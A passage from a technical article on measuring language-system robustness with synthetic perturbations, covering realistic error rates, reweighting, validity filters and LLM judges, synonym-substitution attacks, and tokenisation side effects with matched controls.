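| Participants in Czech web discussions | 15.6% |
| Learners of Czech | 22.1% |

No single error rate would be realistic for all these groups. Most of the texts are essays, and people may write differently when they message a shop.

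The shop can make its own estimate by asking annotators to correct a random sample of messages. To get a rate per site, the tester needs to count correct uses as well as errors. If the corrected messages contain 300 articles and customers left out 45 of them, the omission rate is 15%. With sampling error alone, the true rate could plausibly be between about 11% and 19%, and the range is wider if a few customers wrote many of the messages. Rare errors are harder to measure. A misspelling that occurs once in 10,000 words has an 82% chance of not appearing in a sample of 2,000 words.

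Frequencies also don't transfer automatically to a new kind of text. Han took dialect markers from spoken conversations and applied them to formal sentences written by a language model. The rules could apply only 22% to 62% as often there as in real dialect. In a small trial, asking the model for colloquial sentences raised the figure from 39% to about 80%. Setting the probability of every change to 1 did not close the gap, because the rules covered too few markers.

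### Correcting a sample drawn at the wrong rates

A tester who drew examples at the wrong rates doesn't have to run the system again. Each result can get a weight equal to the real probability of the perturbed example divided by the probability with which the program drew it:

w = P_real(x′ | x) / P_drawn(x′ | x)

The corrected score is Σ wS / Σ w, where S is the score of each example and w is its weight. Suppose the program drew *deliverd*, *delivired* and *dekivered* equally often, and the system was right on 90%, 80% and 30% of the messages containing them. The unweighted accuracy is 66.7%. If people write the three forms in proportions of 80%, 15% and 5%, the weights are 2.4, 0.45 and 0.15, and the corrected accuracy is 85.5%.

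Reweighting makes the result less precise because the result then depends heavily on the examples with large weights. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σ w)² / Σ w². In this example, 300 draws give about the same precision as 150 draws at the real frequencies.

Reweighting also can't add examples the program never sampled. For example, Multi-VALUE always applies pervasive dialect features, so no weighting can add the sentences in which speakers would leave them out. Reweighting doesn't help with a worst-case score either, because that score takes the minimum and ignores how common each example is.

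### Why to report a curve

Different groups of users make errors at different rates, so a score measured at one error rate applies to some of a system's users at most. Reporting the score at several rates lets readers find the results that apply to them.

Náplava and colleagues scaled their error profiles up and down, to a maximum of 30% of tokens, and found that performance fell roughly linearly as errors increased. The decline was similar for Czech learners and native speakers, although the two groups make different mistakes, so the researchers concluded that the amount of error matters far more than the mix of types. Their results on recognising names are an exception. Lowercasing the whole text lowered F1 by more than 30 points in English and Czech but by only 9 in German. German capitalises all nouns, so a capital letter is a weaker sign of a name.

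It is also useful to plot accuracy against the number of edits. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) reports accuracy with typos in 1 to 16 tokens, and larger models kept more of their accuracy than smaller ones. All the curves start at 100% because the test used only questions that each model had answered correctly on clean text. They therefore show how much accuracy each model lost, but not which was most accurate overall.

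Golsefid reduces each curve to a "collapse point", the lowest of five severity levels at which accuracy drops below 80% of the model's accuracy on unaltered problems. In tests of four models, the collapse point depended on the kind of change. Golsefid also reports a "stability" score, an average that gives more weight to examples whose text changed more. This reweighting doesn't estimate performance for any particular group of users.

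A report should also mark the range of error rates that testers found in users' own text, so that readers don't mistake the far end of the curve for ordinary use.

### Language models as samplers

Rules select where to change a sentence without regard to its meaning, whereas a language model can use the whole context. For average-case tests, Tan and colleagues suggested Polyjuice (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021), a version of the language model GPT-2 trained to rewrite sentences. The tester supplies a sentence and a code for the kind of change, such as negation or deletion, and can mark where to make it.

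Polyjuice's codes are broader than most dimensions. Its code for lexical changes lets the model replace a word but doesn't specify which property of the word should vary. Polyjuice also samples rewrites according to probabilities learned in training, not how often users write them, so its samples may not meet Tan and colleagues' requirement that average-case tests reflect real frequencies.

Newer prompts describe the dimension in more detail. *DialectLLM* (2026) gives a language model the previous turns of a conversation, one dialect rule with an example, and people's comments on how to apply it. The model must explain every change, and it may skip the rule where it would sound unnatural. Letting the model skip the rule addresses the complaint that synthetic dialect puts a feature everywhere it can go. But the feature's frequency now depends on the model, and the tester has to count occurrences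 to know it.

Tests of AI assistants often have a language model play the customer. One prompt in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) specifies careless typing, with transposed letters, missing letters and missed spaces in "roughly 1 in 5 words", but nothing in the prompt enforces that rate. The model also makes up the message as it types, so there is no source example with the same content and clean spelling. If the assistant does badly, the cause could be the typos or something else in the simulated customer's message.

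Comparisons with people suggest that these other differences are substantial. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users behaved more alike than the people did, gave more information at the start and objected less when something went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users made assistants look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. The simulations were least representative of speakers of African American English and Indian English, who are among the people a dialect test is for.

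A tester can regain some control by letting the language model propose versions and using a program to choose among them. The program compares each version with the source example and discards it if anything other than the dimension under test has changed. It then reweights the remaining versions to match the frequencies in users' text. This works well for small edits such as verb endings, but it is much harder for dialect or formality, where a natural rewrite may change several parts of the sentence.

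### Do synthetic samples predict natural results?

Ravichander and colleagues directly compared synthetic and natural keyboard errors. For the synthetic errors, they replaced a letter with one next to it on the keyboard in about 25% of the words in a question. For the natural errors, three people retyped the questions without seeing what they were typing, which left errors in about 9% of the words. Across four models, the average F1 score fell by 11.1 points with the synthetic errors and 2.4 points with the natural ones.

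The researchers attribute this gap to the different error rates. If performance falls linearly with the error rate, as Náplava and colleagues found, synthetic errors at a rate of 9% would have lowered it by about 4 points. So the different rates seem to explain most of the gap, but not all.

The models ranked in the same order by F1 on synthetic and natural errors, and Ravichander and colleagues conclude that synthetic tests can help with choosing a model. But two of the models were well behind the other two, so scores on clean text already showed most of that order. The informative comparison is between BERT and RoBERTa. BERT was ahead by 0.2 points on clean questions, while RoBERTa was ahead by 3.3 with synthetic keyboard errors and 1.5 with natural ones. The ranking by how much F1 each model lost was less stable, since BERT lost slightly less than an older model, BiDAF-ELMo, with synthetic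 errors but slightly more with natural ones.

Synthetic speech made the test too easy. BERT's score fell from 84.7 to 77.0 when a computer voice read the questions to a speech recogniser, and to 67.1 when people read them. *On the Impact of Speech Recognition Errors in Passage Retrieval* (2022) also reports a larger drop with human voices, using four non-native speakers of English. The common errors were similar for both kinds of voice but much more prominent with human ones.

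Synthetic dialect also seems to have been too easy. For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 reasoning problems. GPT-4o, then a leading model, solved 83.2% of the originals and 71.6% of the rewritten versions. Inserting dialect features by rule lowered scores less, as did other synthetic changes. The researchers think the rules leave out conversational habits that the speakers included.

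Much of GPT-4o's loss came from one set of planning problems, where its score fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. When the prompt asked the model to reason step by step, the score on these problems fell only from 76.2% to 66.2%. The measured loss on the human-written dialect therefore depended partly on the prompt.

More recently, Wu and colleagues tested models on natural edits from Wikipedia, although many of these edits improve the text. On the full test sets, the edits lowered the F1 scores of 16 older models by less than 2%. The researchers then selected passages on which those models had failed, and on these GPT-4o lost 6% to 8% of its score and one smaller model lost 28%. This selection makes the second test closer to a worst-case test, so its larger losses don't mean that natural edits are more harmful than synthetic ones. They leave the relation between natural and synthetic robustness to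 future work.

Several studies show instead that synthetic text is useful for training. In *Dialect-Robust Speech Language Models with Synthetic Pseudo-Dialect Augmentation* (2026), training on imitation German dialect improved translation of real dialect speech by 0.90 BLEU over training on synthetic standard speech. However, a model can learn something useful from imperfect imitations even if its score on them is a poor estimate of its score with real speakers.

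Han's Korean experiments show how a comparison with real data can mislead. Han measured how much of the improvement from training on real dialect a model could get from synthetic dialect. Counting known dialect words gave 92%, but a comparison with sentences that people had written gave 72%. The synthesis rules could produce every word on the scoring list. When Han withheld a fifth of the words from the rules and scored the model on those, the 92% figure fell to 8%. Checks of whether a test distribution resembles real text should therefore use features that played no part in building it.

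Náplava and colleagues' test set avoids this problem. It consists of 2,223 sentences that users typed into a translation website, each with a manual correction and an English translation. On synthetic errors, a system trained on text with errors translated better than one that ran a grammar corrector first, and both beat the ordinary system. The ranking was the same on the real sentences, with BLEU scores of 47.0, 44.1 and 43.3. The ordinary system scored 50.9 on the corrected sentences, so the real errors lowered its score by 7.6 points.

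A shop could run the same check on a few hundred of its own messages. The program adds synthetic errors to the corrected versions at the rate the annotators found in the originals. If the system loses about as much accuracy on these altered messages as on the ones customers sent, the shop has some reason to trust the synthetic test for that system and that group of customers.

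## Checking that the perturbed example keeps its meaning and its correct answer

Suppose the shop's system has to work out what a customer wants done. Each of these edits gives it a different request:

| Dimension | Source example | Perturbed example | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | I want to return the shirts | I want to return the shorts | The product, because *i* and *o* are neighbouring keys |
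| Inflection | I cancelled my order | I cancel my order | An earlier cancellation became a request to cancel now |
| Synonyms | I want to return the case | I want to return the suit | The product, because *suit* means *case* only in a law court |

An invariance test fails a system that reads the message correctly and changes its answer after one of these edits, but passes a system that overlooks the edit.

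A perturbed text that keeps its meaning usually keeps its correct answer. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, imagine an exception in which a system sorts passages into modern and Early Modern English. Changing *why* to *wherefore* keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. The meaning can also change while the correct answer stays the same. If the shop's system only has to separate returns from complaints, "I want to return the shorts" is still a return. Scoring depends on the correct answer, so the tester ultimately has to check that the answer is still correct. Checking meaning is stricter than most tasks need, but the same check can serve many tasks.

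### Synonym attacks that rarely used synonyms

Much of the evidence on invalid perturbations comes from studies of attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined 26,600 words that one attack had replaced using WordNet. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms of the word as used in the sentence, while 75.4% matched a different sense of the word. For example, WordNet lists *urge* as a synonym of *recommend*, but not in the sense used in "I highly recommend it". The percentages are approximate because a program identified each word's sense, and such programs make mistakes.

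Other attacks took their replacements from word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, with similar numbers for words with related meanings. Others hid a word and had BERT predict what could fill the gap. Chiang and Lee found that a list of 30 candidates contained, on average, 0.22 synonyms in the right sense when it came from embeddings and 0.08 when it came from BERT. BERT's lists contained nearly as many antonyms, 0.06 on average, because antonyms can fit the same gap, as *good* and *bad* do in "The food was ___".

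The replacements often damaged grammar too. Morris and colleagues show that an attack called TextFooler turned "A grating, emaciated flick" into "A grates, lanky flick". In another review, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

The search adds to the problem. An attack keeps replacements that change the model's output, and a word with a different meaning is especially likely to change it. Invalid examples can therefore be much more common among an attack's successes than among the candidates it tries.

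### What people made of the altered texts

Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes made by two attacks preserved the meaning of a passage, on a scale where 3 meant "not sure" and 5 meant "strongly agree". TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28, and the second attack's averaged 2.70. A grammar checker found new errors in 38% of the altered texts.

The researchers then made TextFooler stricter, so that people agreed on average that its edits preserved meaning. Its success rate against BERT fell by 71 to 88 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The original attack produced 7,382 successful examples from 9,595 film-review sentences, and the stricter one produced 825. BERT was less fragile than the original success rates suggested, but it still failed on some edits that preserved meaning. Changing *film* to *films* in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" changed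 its prediction from negative to positive.

Later studies reported very different shares of invalid examples. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) reported the highest in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, estimating that 96% to 99% of the successful examples from four attacks did not preserve meaning. People rated individual replacements, and even for the best attack only 24% reached "somewhat agree". An example counted as valid only if all its replacements reached that rating, so an example with three replacements had an estimated 0.24³, or 1.4%, chance of being valid.

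Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, had 378 people read reviews altered by nine attacks and say whether each was positive or negative. Participants' answers differed from the dataset's label for 28% of the altered reviews, all of which the researchers treat as invalid. But participants also disagreed with the label for 11% of the unaltered reviews, so the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points. Participants suspected that a computer had changed the text in 60% of the altered reviews and 21% of the originals.

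*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) is often cited for the finding that around 90% of adversarial examples are invalid. That figure includes the 60% to 80% that software had already removed because they didn't fool other models or had too many changed words. Wang, Xu and colleagues discarded 30% to 40% of the rest because fewer than four of five annotators agreed on a label, and 20% to 30% because the agreed label had changed.

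So the share of invalid examples depends heavily on whether researchers count a changed meaning, a changed label or disagreement between annotators. It also depends on the kind of edit. Among the word-level attacks in *Adversarial GLUE*, annotators agreed most on the examples made by inserting typos, in all five tasks. Small spelling changes are probably safer than synonym replacement, but a tester still has to check them.

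### Filters and what they miss

The simplest filter is a rule that protects certain words from being changed. MulTypo protects numbers, and a program can also protect negations, names and product terms. If *shirts* is on the protected list, the program can't change it to *shorts*. But someone has to think of each term in advance, and meaning can depend on words that look unimportant, such as the first *as* in "twice as many as". Protection also excludes errors that customers really make, such as mistyped order numbers.

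Some edits that produce another real word obscure the meaning more than others. When Tran's perturber turns "Which of the following" into "Which off the following", any reader can tell that the writer meant *of*. But if an edit turns "I want to return the shirts" into "I want to return the shorts", no reader can tell that the writer meant *shirts*. A useful criterion is whether a competent reader could work out the intended request from the perturbed text alone.

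Testers can use similarity thresholds to try to measure meaning directly. Software represents the original and altered texts as lists of numbers and calculates their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. The tester discards any altered text that scores below a chosen value. Morris and colleagues had to raise TextFooler's threshold for pairs of words from 0.5 to 0.90 before people agreed that it preserved meaning, and they set its threshold for sentences at 0.98.

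High sentence similarity still doesn't guarantee that the meaning is preserved, because a sentence with one wrong word can closely resemble the original. Hauser and colleagues studied an attack that required a sentence similarity of at least 0.936, yet people accepted only 3% of its replacements. Hauser and colleagues also found valid replacements below the thresholds that Morris and colleagues recommend, so a strict threshold discards good examples along with bad ones.

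Some testers add a grammar checker. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that one reported errors in 17.7% of altered texts, while people said the alterations had introduced errors in 40.6%. Chiang and Lee found that a checker missed most wrong verb forms. In a test of inflection, a better checker would not help, because it would remove the errors the tester introduced on purpose.

Human judgement is the standard for the other filters, but people's answers depend on how the question is worded. Morris and colleagues warn that people may call two long texts "similar" when they differ by only a few words, even if those words change the meaning. They recommend asking whether the changes preserve the meaning, and Hauser and colleagues also highlighted the changed word. When people see both versions, the original may help them understand a garbled sentence they couldn't have understood alone. To check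 the correct answer, it is better to show only the perturbed example, and to include some unaltered texts to measure how often people disagree with the answer key anyway.

A language model can make the same judgement at much lower cost. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) uses a model as a judge after finding that generated paraphrases sometimes drifted in meaning. It keeps a paraphrase only if the judge finds the same intent and constraints, with no requirement added or removed. For *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), people checked 1,072 pairs of questions that an automatic filter of this kind had accepted, and agreed with the filter on 96.9% to 98.0% of them, depending on the benchmark. About 2% to 3% of the accepted pairs may therefore be invalid. People saw only accepted pairs, so the check doesn't measure how many valid pairs the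 filter rejected.

A judge therefore needs to be tested both for missing changes that matter and for reacting to changes that don't. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) does this for language models that grade other models' answers, using some edits that should reverse the grade and others, such as a new layout, that shouldn't. For a judge of meaning, the tester could mix pairs that differ in meaning, like *shirts* and *shorts*, with pairs that differ only by a typo, like *delivered* and *deliverd*, and count both kinds of mistake.

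Golsefid gave each family of perturbations its own acceptance checks because no single filter suits every dimension. Software first checks that the quantities in a maths problem are unchanged. For paraphrases, misspellings and added context, a language model then checks whether the perturbed text entails the original, meaning that the original must be true if the perturbed text is. A problem with "Two of the eggs broke" added could pass that check and still have a different answer, so a judge must also confirm that added material is irrelevant. Formatting changes skip the entailment check because they leave every word in place.

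Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 (78.8%) passed the gates. Golsefid acknowledges that the gates rely partly on language models and says that future work should compare a sample with human judgements.

### What perturber's measurements show

Tran measured how often perturber's edits preserve meaning by having the language model Llama-3.3-70B compare 313 pairs of original and perturbed texts, three times each. The model classified the meaning as unchanged in all the pairs with formatting changes and in 74% of those with word-level edits, such as typos and synonyms. The average was 67% for all the perturbations that Tran's catalogue lists as natural and meaning-preserving, and 15% for those that deliberately change the content, such as adding hidden instructions.

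Tran attributes some of the low scores to the design of the edits. For example, one family puts an emotional plea before the question, and the judge may reasonably treat the edited version as a different message. But a quarter of the word-level pairs also failed, and the word-level family contains most of the spelling operations. All 313 pairs came from only six source texts, as Tran points out, so these rates may not hold for other texts.

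Tran pairs the judge with edit distance, which measures how many characters changed relative to the length of the text. If the perturbations hardly changed the text, a judge could get a perfect score by answering "same" every time. The median distance ranged from 0.13 for character-level edits to 0.52 for rewrites by a language model, so the texts had changed. Tran did not use embedding similarity because it largely repeats the judge's verdict. Its correlation with the verdict was 0.57, compared with −0.37 for edit distance.

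The correlation between edit distance and the verdict is −0.37, which is moderate, though Tran describes the two as "nearly orthogonal". The judge was less likely to return "same" when more of the text had changed. Edit distance also can't reveal a wrong verdict. Changing *shirts* to *shorts* alters only one character, so edit distance wouldn't expose a judge that missed the change.

Tran's table of examples, one from each family, contains two doubtful verdicts. In one, a perturbation meant to reframe the task turned "What is the capital of France" into a question beginning "Why did the capital of France", and the judge called the meaning the same. Tran shortens the texts for display, but a question beginning this way asks for a reason, and "Paris" would not answer it. In the other, the perturbation replaced straight quotation marks with curly ones in a piece of JSON, a format programs use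 to exchange data. A person would read both versions the same way, but JSON requires straight marks, so a program would reject the altered text.

The judge marked both examples "same", so the 67% average may include some pairs whose meaning changed. Some of the remaining 33% may be valid pairs that the judge wrongly rejected. Having people check a sample from each group would show which mistake is more common.

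### How filtering changes the sample

Like any rule that discards results, a filter changes the test distribution, even when all its decisions are right. If a(x′) is the probability that the filter accepts x′, the distribution of accepted examples is

P_kept(x′ | x) = P_d(x′ | x) · a(x′) / Σ P_d(z | x) · a(z)

where the sum runs over all the perturbed examples z that the program could draw. Heavy edits are more likely to change the meaning, so filters tend to leave a milder sample.

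Suppose the shop generates 500 messages with light misspellings and 500 with heavy ones. The filter accepts 95% of the light group and 50% of the heavy group. The system is right on 90% of the accepted light messages and 60% of the accepted heavy ones. Heavy messages make up 34% of the accepted messages instead of half, and overall accuracy is 79.7%. Weighting the two groups equally lowers it to 75%.

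Reweighting works only if the accepted messages in each group are as difficult as the valid ones that the filter rejected. A language-model judge may break this condition, because it can have trouble with the same misspellings as the model under test. It would then reject valid messages because they are hard to read, and the tested model would look more reliable than it is.

A single acceptance rate hides these differences. Golsefid gives the number of admitted tests for each family, from 818 for formatting to 389 for unanswerable problems, but gives only a total for the candidates. For each operation and perturbation rate, a tester should report how many examples were generated, how many each filter rejected, and how many source examples had no acceptable version left. People should also check a random sample of the rejected examples to estimate how many were valid.

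### What a few invalid items do to the score

If 5% of the perturbed examples in a test have a new correct answer that the tester hasn't noticed, a perfect system will give answers that don't match the answer key on those examples, and its average-case score will be 95%.

A worst-case test gives the system several chances to meet an invalid example. If each of k candidates is invalid with probability 5%, independently of the others, the formula given earlier for real failures puts the perfect system's score at 0.95^k:

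| Candidates per source example | Score of a perfect system |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% |
| 5 | 77.4% |
| 10 | 59.9% |
| 20 | 35.8% |
| 50 | 7.7% |

The score falls less if most of the invalid candidates come from a few source examples. This is likely, because some sentences are harder than others to perturb without changing their meaning or correct answer.

In an average-case test, the tester can account for invalid examples. Let A be the system's accuracy on valid examples, r the share of examples that are invalid, and c the share of those invalid examples on which the system still gives the old answer. The observed score is (1 − r)A + rc. If the score is 85.5% and r is 5%, then A is 90% if the system never gives the old answer on invalid examples and 84.7% if it always does. Invalid examples can therefore raise the score of a system that ignores the edit, because its old answer is still marked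 correct.

This correction isn't practical for a worst-case test, but the test keeps only one example for each source example, so people can check the failures by hand. If that example is invalid, the program should resume searching for a valid failure. Wang and colleagues filtered their examples after the attacks had finished, and counted a discarded example as an unsuccessful attack even if a longer search might have found a valid one. Morris and colleagues avoided this by applying their stricter thresholds at every step of the search.

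### When the correct answer should change

A system can pass every invariance test by ignoring small changes, so a tester also needs edits that should change the answer. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) made such edits to 50 programming exercises by replacing a decisive word, such as changing *max* to *min*. Six language models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then wrote programs for the altered exercises.

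The researchers ran these programs against the original exercises' tests. If a program passed, it had solved the old problem, and if it failed, they counted it as having adapted. Only 54% failed. This probably overstates how many programs solved the new problem, because a program that solved neither problem would also have failed. To measure correct adaptation, the researchers would have needed new tests for each altered exercise.

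Another experiment by Ismailov and Asanova shows why passing an invariance test can be misleading. They deleted 90% of the words in the exercises but left the descriptive name of the function the model had to write. The models still passed the original tests in about 85% of cases. The researchers conclude that the name alone was often enough for a model to reproduce a familiar solution.

The researchers also replaced ordinary words with technical terms, such as *characters* with *phonemes* (units of sound). It is unclear whether a program should then behave differently, and they treat these edits as a grey zone. Without an agreed correct answer, such examples can be used to check whether a model's output changed, but not whether it was right.

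A new answer needs its own checks. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) changes a fact in the documents that a system has to rely on, and accepts the edit only if it passes five of them. Suppose the shop's returns policy changes from 30 days to 14:

- The new value must be of the same type as the old one, here a number of days, and the text must remain grammatical.
- A system that follows the documents must now give a different answer.
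- Every altered passage must support 14 days, and none may still support 30.
- The old figure, and any detail that would give it away, must be gone.
- The original passages must support the old answer and contradict the new one.

Some perturbations make declining to answer the correct response, as in Golsefid's unanswerable maths problems. A judge first confirmed that the problems had no answer. Three of the four models refused or pointed out the flaw in only 7% to 8% of the problems with an impossible premise. They usually calculated a number instead, and some of those numbers could have counted as correct under the original answer key.

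The message about the shorts could also stay in the shop's test with a new answer. If the system's input is only the message, the new answer is a return of shorts. If the input also shows that the customer bought shirts and no shorts, the system should ask which item the customer means.

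## Separating the dimension from side effects of the edit

A perturbed example can keep its meaning and correct answer and still differ from the source example in more than the dimension under test. Misspelling a word, for example, usually adds tokens and replaces a common string with a rare one, and it may change the length of the text. An operation that can apply in many places can alter more of a message than one that can apply in only a few. Any of these side effects could lower the score by itself.

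### One misspelled word and one re-inflected word

The German word *heute* ("today") is a single token for Llama-2-7B, an open language model. *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (Srivastava and Chiang, 2026) shows that changing one letter, to *helte*, splits it into two tokens, *hel* and *te*. For inflection, *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of *dogs*, which one tokeniser may store whole and another may split into *dog* and *s*.

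| Edit | Tokens before | Tokens after | Change in length | Resulting form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *heute* to *helte* | 1 | 2 (*hel*, *te*) | None | Not a German word |
| *dog* to *dogs*, stored whole | 1 | 1 | One letter longer | Common word |
| *dog* to *dogs*, split | 1 | 2 (*dog*, *s*) | One letter longer | Common word |

The misspelling and the split plural both add one token, but they leave the model with different information. The split plural keeps the token for the animal, *dog*, and adds *s*, while the misspelling produces *hel* and *te*, which are both unrelated to "today". Equalising only the number of tokens therefore doesn't make the two edits comparable.

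Token count is also tied to word frequency, because tokenisers mostly split rare strings. Altıntaş and colleagues note that a tokeniser trained on web pages is more likely to have a single token for *teh*, a frequent misspelling of *the*. But *teh* also appears many times in the training data of a language model trained on similar pages. If the model handles *teh* better than other misspellings, the reason could be the single token or the repeated exposure during training.

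Comparisons between different sentences are hard to interpret because the sentences may differ in more than the dimension under test. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) reports that language models generally do better on inputs in which the tokeniser splits no word. One of its examples contains *Ostriches*, which the tokeniser splits into *O*, *str*, *ich* and *es*. But a sentence about ostriches also has rarer vocabulary than most, and the model may know less about the subject. To isolate the effect of splitting, a tester has to compare differently tokenised versions of the same sentence.

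### Character edits and word deletions at the same rate

The four- to tenfold gap mentioned earlier, between replacing characters and deleting words at the same rate, comes from an August 2026 study by Tao and colleagues. They measured how much an edit disturbs the token sequence by counting the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the old sequence into the new one.

The same rate applies to characters in character replacement and to words in word deletion. In a message of ten five-letter words, a 10% rate replaces five letters on average but deletes only one word. Those five letters fall in about four different words, since 10 × (1 − 0.9⁵) = 4.1. The gap per edit is smaller. At this rate, replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, depending on the tokeniser, and deleting one word changed 1.0 to 1.7. So character replacement disturbs the sequence more, partly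 because each edit changes more tokens and partly because there are more edits.

Tao and colleagues then examined how much models differ in their response. They tested nine sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers so that software can compare meanings, and 18 language models. For each rate, they divided the standard deviation of the models' results by the mean, and then averaged over the rates:

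| Models | Variation with word deletion | Variation with character replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Nine sentence-embedding models | 2.2% | 14.2% |
| 18 language models | 2.0% | 4.8% |

These percentages measure how much the models differ from one another, not how much performance they lose. At a 10% edit rate, the embedding models kept 87% to 89% of their clean score after word deletion and 51% to 63% after character replacement. The language model results measure how much next-token probabilities changed, so the two rows aren't on the same scale.

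Their explanation is that different tokenisers split a damaged word differently, whereas deleting a word leaves the other tokens unchanged. When they compared only embedding models that share a tokeniser, the variation under character replacement fell from 14.2% to 5.6% in one group and 8.6% in another. This fits the explanation, although models that share a tokeniser often have similar designs and training, which could also reduce the variation.

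A better test changes the side effect while keeping the share of characters replaced fixed. Tao and colleagues did this by grouping the replaced characters into runs of different lengths. Longer runs damage fewer words, so they disturb fewer tokens. Replacing runs of twelve characters instead of single characters reduced the disturbance from 0.73 to 0.36 per original token. Variation between the embedding models fell from 14.3% to 5.6%.

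When a word edit and a character edit disturbed the token sequence equally, the word edit still moved a model's internal representation of the text about three times as far. Deleting a word removes its meaning, but a reader can often still recognize a misspelled word. Tao and colleagues therefore call token disturbance a mediator, a step through which the edit affects the result, but say it doesn't fully explain the effect.

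### When the token count enters the score

Some side effects change the measurement itself. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured GPT-2's average negative log-likelihood per token on a set of encyclopedia passages. Higher values mean worse prediction. The average was 3.92 for clean passages and 7.21 after 30% of the characters were randomly replaced. At 50% replacement, it fell to 6.73, so the more heavily damaged text appeared easier to predict.

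The model's own output moved in the other direction. The difference between what it wrote after a clean passage and after a perturbed one rose from 0.88 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. A likely reason for the conflict is that heavy damage breaks words into single-character tokens. The average is over tokens, and a random character is easier to guess than a random word because there are fewer than a hundred common characters but tens of thousands of tokens.

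*Mind Your Inflections! Improving NLP for Non-Standard Englishes with Base-Inflection Encoding* (2020) faced a similar problem. An early version divided a model's prediction score by the number of subword tokens. The later version divides by the number of words, which stays the same however the tokeniser splits them. Accuracy avoids the problem because each message counts once, whatever its length in tokens.

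### Matched controls

The simplest design applies one operation at a time, as in the library by Tran described earlier. This measures the operation's effect on the score, side effects included, but can't by itself show that one kind of change is harder for a model than another. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) rewrote prompts in five ways and measured how far each moved the text from the original in an embedding model's representation. Adding ambiguity moved it by about 0.07 and adding typing errors by about 0.36. If the typing errors hurt performance more, the size of the change could be the reason.

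A matched control is a second perturbation that has the same side effect as the first but doesn't change the dimension under test. For example, Tao and colleagues' word-deletion program also tidied the spacing of the remaining text, so they compared its output with clean text tidied the same way. Comparing the output with the untidied original exaggerated the differences between the language models.

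Other side effects need other controls, and each control has a weakness:

| Side effect of a misspelling | Possible control | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More tokens | The correct word, split into as many tokens | The pieces still spell the right word |
| A rarer string | A correctly spelled but rare synonym | It may change the meaning |
| A longer or shorter text | A neutral phrase added to or removed from the message | It changes the content |
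| More altered words | A harmless change, such as a capital letter, in as many words | It may add tokens of its own |

#### The same positions

Chan and colleagues, in September 2026, used a control that matches the place and number of edits. Their attack, a variant of an older method called HotFlip, works on tokens:

1. It picks a set share of the token positions at random.
2. At each one, it uses the model's gradient, which estimates how a small change would affect the loss, to list 50 promising replacements.
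3. It tries them and keeps the one that most increases the negative log-likelihood. If none increases it, the original token stays.

For every replacement the attack kept, the control put a random token in the same position. With attempts at 5% of positions, GPT-2's negative log-likelihood rose from 3.92 to 4.81 with random tokens and to 5.38 with the attack. Random tokens reproduced about three fifths of the attack's increase (0.89 of 1.46). With attempts at 30%, they reproduced about two thirds. The attack also did more damage than random tokens in the five other models, at both rates.

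The remaining two fifths can't come from the number or position of the edits, because those were the same. Chan and colleagues attribute it to the choice of replacement, which the design supports. But the control doesn't show which property of the replacements matters. For instance, the attack may have favoured rare tokens, and the random tokens weren't matched to it in frequency. The attack also selected tokens for their effect on the measure used in the comparison, which gave it some advantage. The effect on generated text is a fairer check. The gap there was smaller but in the same direction. At the lower rate, the difference from the clean output was 0.25 for the attack and 0.18 for random tokens.

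#### The same amount of fragmentation

Srivastava and Chiang matched perturbations by how finely they break up words. In their August 2026 study, they tested which kinds of altered training text help a model with dialects it has never seen. They continued training Llama-2-7B on several versions of German, Italian and Arabic web text. One version had random letter errors, at most one per word. Another kept every letter but made the tokeniser skip some of its usual merges, which split words into smaller pieces.

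To make the letter errors and the skipped merges comparable, they first measured how many tokens per word and characters per token the letter errors produced. For each language, they then set the maximum rate of skipped merges so that the unaltered text broke up to the same extent. They matched a version with imitated sound changes in the same way. A version that swapped whole tokens for random ones couldn't be matched this way because it left the token boundaries unchanged. They capped the swaps at 5% of tokens, since random tokens distort the meaning more.

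They also checked how the errors compare with real dialect:

| Text | Tokens per word | Characters per token |
|---|---|---|
| Standard German | 1.78 | 3.29 |
| German dialects | 1.88 | 2.82 |
| Standard German with a letter error in 25% of words | 1.96 | 2.98 |

In German, dialect fragments text about as much as letter errors in a quarter of the words, though the errors add more tokens per word and the dialect has shorter tokens. In Italian, dialect raised tokens per word from 1.82 to 2.14, while letter errors at the same rate raised them only to 1.98. A tester who wants letter errors as a control for dialect therefore has to set the error rate for each language.

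Srivastava and Chiang tested the trained models on real dialect text in nine combinations of language and task. Training with letter errors gave better results than training with skipped merges in six of them. When the task was to recognise what German dialect speakers were asking a digital assistant to do, accuracy was 71.2% after training with letter errors, 63.3% with skipped merges and 65.4% with unaltered text. Skipped merges beat unaltered text in only two of the nine combinations, by less than a point each time.

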